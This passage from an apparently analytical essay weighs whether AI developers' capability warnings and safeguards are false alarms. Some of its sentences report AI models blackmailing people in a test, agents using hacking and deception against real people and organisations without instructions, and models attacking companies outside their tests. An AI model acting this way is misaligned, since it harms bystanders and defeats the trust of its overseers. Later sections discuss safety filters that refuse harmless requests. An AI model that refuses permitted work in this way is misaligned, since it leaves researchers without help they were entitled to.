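Sacks was less generous on X the same month. In *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic*, Tangermann quotes him as writing that a growing number of people wondered whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf", and that the company would have "a serious credibility problem" if threats related to Mythos did not materialise.

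He also attacked the experiment in which models resorted to blackmail. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had reworked their prompt more than 200 times to get a headline, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild". His complaint about the set-up is fair, but his claim that nobody had seen such behaviour has held up less well. Three months after his remarks, agents in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute acted against real people and organisations without instructions to do so. They used hacking and deception rather than blackmail, but this was the kind of unscripted misconduct he said nobody had observed.

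In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the writer Gary Marcus notes that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Clark all signed the GPT-2 announcement before they left to found Anthropic, and accuses them of repeating a "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years. Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, likens Anthropic to a boy who cries wolf while selling shares in the wolf.

### Frightening findings on launch day

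Alarming findings often appear alongside new products, but this timing hardly helps to distinguish sincere companies from cynical ones, since both would publish at launch. Anthropic, for example, published its 120-page safety report on Opus 4, including the blackmail result, when it launched the model. An honest company would do the same because it finishes testing a model shortly before release, and customers and outside researchers want the results when the model comes out.

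A Fortune (2025) commentary on the Opus 4 launch described the disclosures as transparency and asked whether a backlash would discourage other companies from being as open. That is a real danger, because if the press and politicians treat every bad test result as an advertisement, a company can protect itself by publishing fewer bad results.

Other facts distinguish better between the two explanations. A company that used fear to sell models would have little reason to announce that a new one was below its threshold, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. It would also rather make frightening claims about its models' power than admit embarrassing failures to control them, yet Anthropic has disclosed that its models attacked companies that had nothing to do with its tests. The restriction on Mythos Preview is more ambiguous evidence. It kept Anthropic from selling the model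 widely, but a product that is supposedly too dangerous for the public also sounds impressive to the large organisations allowed to use it.

None of this rules out mixed motives. Pietsch reports that Sacks made his October 2025 charge of fear-mongering in reply to a post by Clark, which Ingram identifies as the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". There was no product launch to explain the essay, but Clark may have believed every word of it and also known that it would help Anthropic's case for regulation.

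### What eighteen quiet months are worth

Suppose one person thinks the yearly chance of an AI-assisted catastrophe is 1% and another thinks it is 0.1%. No such catastrophe occurred in the roughly eighteen months between the launch of Opus 4 and late 2026. Both people would have expected this, since the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for that long was 98.5% on the first estimate (0.99^1.5) and 99.85% on the second (0.999^1.5).

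Someone who began by considering the two figures equally likely should now give the higher one a 49.7% chance of being correct. At this rate, it would take about 120 years without a catastrophe to make the lower figure three times as likely as the higher one, and about 330 years to make it twenty times as likely.

The absence of a catastrophe does count against extreme predictions, but Anthropic made no such prediction about Opus 4. If somebody had claimed a 50% chance of catastrophe each year, the probability of eighteen months without one would have been only about 35%, and a reader who started with 50% confidence in that claim should lower it to 26%.

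The lack of attacks is also almost no evidence that safeguards work. Suppose the yearly risk of an attack is 1% without safeguards, and the safeguards either do nothing or halve it. If they halve it, the chance of eighteen months without an attack rises from 98.5% to 99.25%. A reader who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the safeguards work should raise that to only 50.2% after those eighteen months. The safeguards may still have prevented an attack that nobody will ever hear about.

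The absence of incidents is stronger evidence against a threat when the predicted harm is common. If a threat model implied four serious incidents a year, the chance of seeing none in eighteen months would be about 0.25%. Sacks's condition for Mythos is therefore reasonable in principle, because criminals attack computers every day and a large jump in their abilities ought to show up. But it would need to apply to a model that attackers can use, and Anthropic had restricted Mythos. Waiting for incidents is hardly a test of a rare threat such as a deliberate epidemic.

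### What would count as a false alarm

Some findings would count against a precaution, even one meant to prevent a rare catastrophe. Later tests might show that the model lacked the dangerous ability. Equally capable models without safeguards might circulate for long enough, among enough people with bad intentions, without causing harm. Or the developer might keep its safeguards whatever the tests showed, which would suggest that the tests had never affected its decision.

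| Case | Did later tests find the ability missing? | What happened with unprotected models of similar ability? | Did the developer lift the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No. It wrote convincing text, and researchers could adapt it for propaganda. | They spread widely, with no major harm traced to them. | Yes, after nine months. |
| Claude Opus 4 | Partly. A laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no large benefit for novices. | No known attack, but the period is too short to mean much. | No. |
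| ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Unknown. No laboratory trial of comparable size has tested them. | As for Opus 4. | No announced reversal. |
| Astra | No. OpenAI concluded that it met the threshold. | Too early to say. | No. |

The laboratory evidence on Opus 4 gives the critics some support. If Anthropic had known the result of Active Site's trial in May 2025, its case for activation would have been weaker, even though the trial left a good deal of uncertainty and did not cover every step in the threshold.

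Open-weight models make the comparison with unprotected systems possible. By late 2026 the best of them were only some months behind the leading closed models, so they had overtaken Opus 4 in general ability. No one is known to have used one in a biological attack. This is slightly more informative than the absence of known attacks using a filtered model, because users can remove an open model's safeguards. But the period is short, such attacks are rare, and general ability may not carry over to virology.

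The same comparison may soon be possible for hacking. In April 2026 Clark told a conference that other companies would have systems like Mythos within months, and that Chinese open-weight models would match it a year to a year and a half after that. On that schedule, the warning about cyberattacks can be tested around 2027 or 2028. If such models circulate freely and losses from cyberattacks barely change, either Anthropic overestimated how much the restriction mattered or defenders used the extra time to fix the flaws. To tell which, researchers would need a record of the flaws defenders fixed before the open models arrived.

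A developer could also remove its own filter once an open model gives attackers the same help, without admitting that the original warning was false.

The developers' record is weakest on lifting safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic said that it might remove or adjust Opus 4's protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. The current version of its policy instead says it will keep or improve them. There is an innocent reason for this, since each new flagship model is more capable than the last and doubts about an old one soon stop mattering. But outsiders cannot tell this apart from a policy of never loosening safeguards. OpenAI did better in 2019, when it said in advance what might change its plan and then released GPT-2 on schedule.

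### How many false alarms should there be?

A developer that says it can't rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold hasn't lied if the model turns out to be below it, unlike the boy in the fable, who knew there was no wolf. A sensible precautionary policy will produce many alarms that turn out this way. If a company activates safeguards whenever it estimates a 20% chance that a model has crossed a threshold, and its estimates are accurate, four out of five activations at that level will prove unnecessary.

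This defence could excuse any number of false alarms unless somebody tracks how often the alarms prove justified. Over a long series of such activations, about one in five should prove justified, and a company whose doubts never come true is exaggerating them. There have been far too few activations so far to judge. Even if every 20% estimate were accurate, there would be a 33% chance that none of five alarms proved justified (0.8^5). Developers also rarely attach a number to "cannot rule out", so nobody can yet check whether they mean 20% or 2%.

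Ingram also points out that the wolf in the fable eventually comes and eats the sheep. This is a warning to the villagers about ignoring the boy, but also to the boy, because his earlier shouts are why nobody came.

### What the caution has cost

The filters most directly burden people whose harmless requests they block. Anthropic calls such errors inevitable. Its filters are not supposed to withhold single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin, but the company admits they often do.

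The best public measurement comes from the research paper behind the filters (Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which found that a version of the system raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Even this small increase matters because attackers are rare. If one request in a million came from someone trying to build a weapon, the filters would refuse about 3,800 harmless requests for each dangerous one they received. Anthropic says it cut such errors considerably before using the filters on Opus 4, though it gave no new figure when it launched them.

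The average also doesn't show which users are affected. Somebody asking for a recipe will never notice a filter for biological weapons. Suppose that biologists send 2% of all requests and receive all the extra refusals. They would then lose 19% of their requests (0.38 ÷ 2). The real share is unknown and may be much smaller, but to measure the burden on science, a developer would have to report refusals among biologists, not among all users.

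Anthropic tries to reduce the burden by exempting vetted organisations from some of the filters. To qualify, an organisation needs an existing relationship with the company, basic security and a history of following its rules. A university laboratory or drug company can probably meet those conditions, but a new start-up may not, and a student working alone can't.

Filters also use computing power. Sharma and colleagues put the overhead at 23.7% of the cost of running the model, while Anthropic described the cost for Opus 4 only as "moderate". By January 2026, Amodei put it at close to 5% for some models. The estimates may not cover the same things, but they suggest that the filters have become cheaper, as Anthropic hoped when it chose to start practising early. OpenAI and Google have not published comparable figures for their safeguards. Anthropic has not said what its 100 security controls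 cost, and some of them slow its own researchers' work.

Lost credibility is harder to measure, and so far the evidence is mixed. In September 2026, Sacks told CBS News that worry about AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*), and Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a hoax. Years of warnings may have made such dismissals easier. But Sacks also holds that developers are responsible for making their products safe. A company that accepts that responsibility has to decide when to take precautions, and will sometimes take them too early.

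In other cases the government believed the warnings, perhaps more than Anthropic wanted. Tangermann reports that officials opposed, on security grounds, the company's plan to give roughly 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a clash with the administration took Anthropic's models offline in June. Axios' sources said that personal friction and the government's struggle to keep up with the technology led officials to use "a blunt instrument". Anthropic's warnings about its own model had helped to frighten those officials.

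Developers could limit this damage with little effort. When they activate a safeguard as a precaution, they could state how likely they think it is that the model has crossed the threshold, name the result that would lead them to lift the safeguard, and publish their conclusion by a fixed date. Sacks and Anthropic would then have a record of each alarm and its outcome to argue over.
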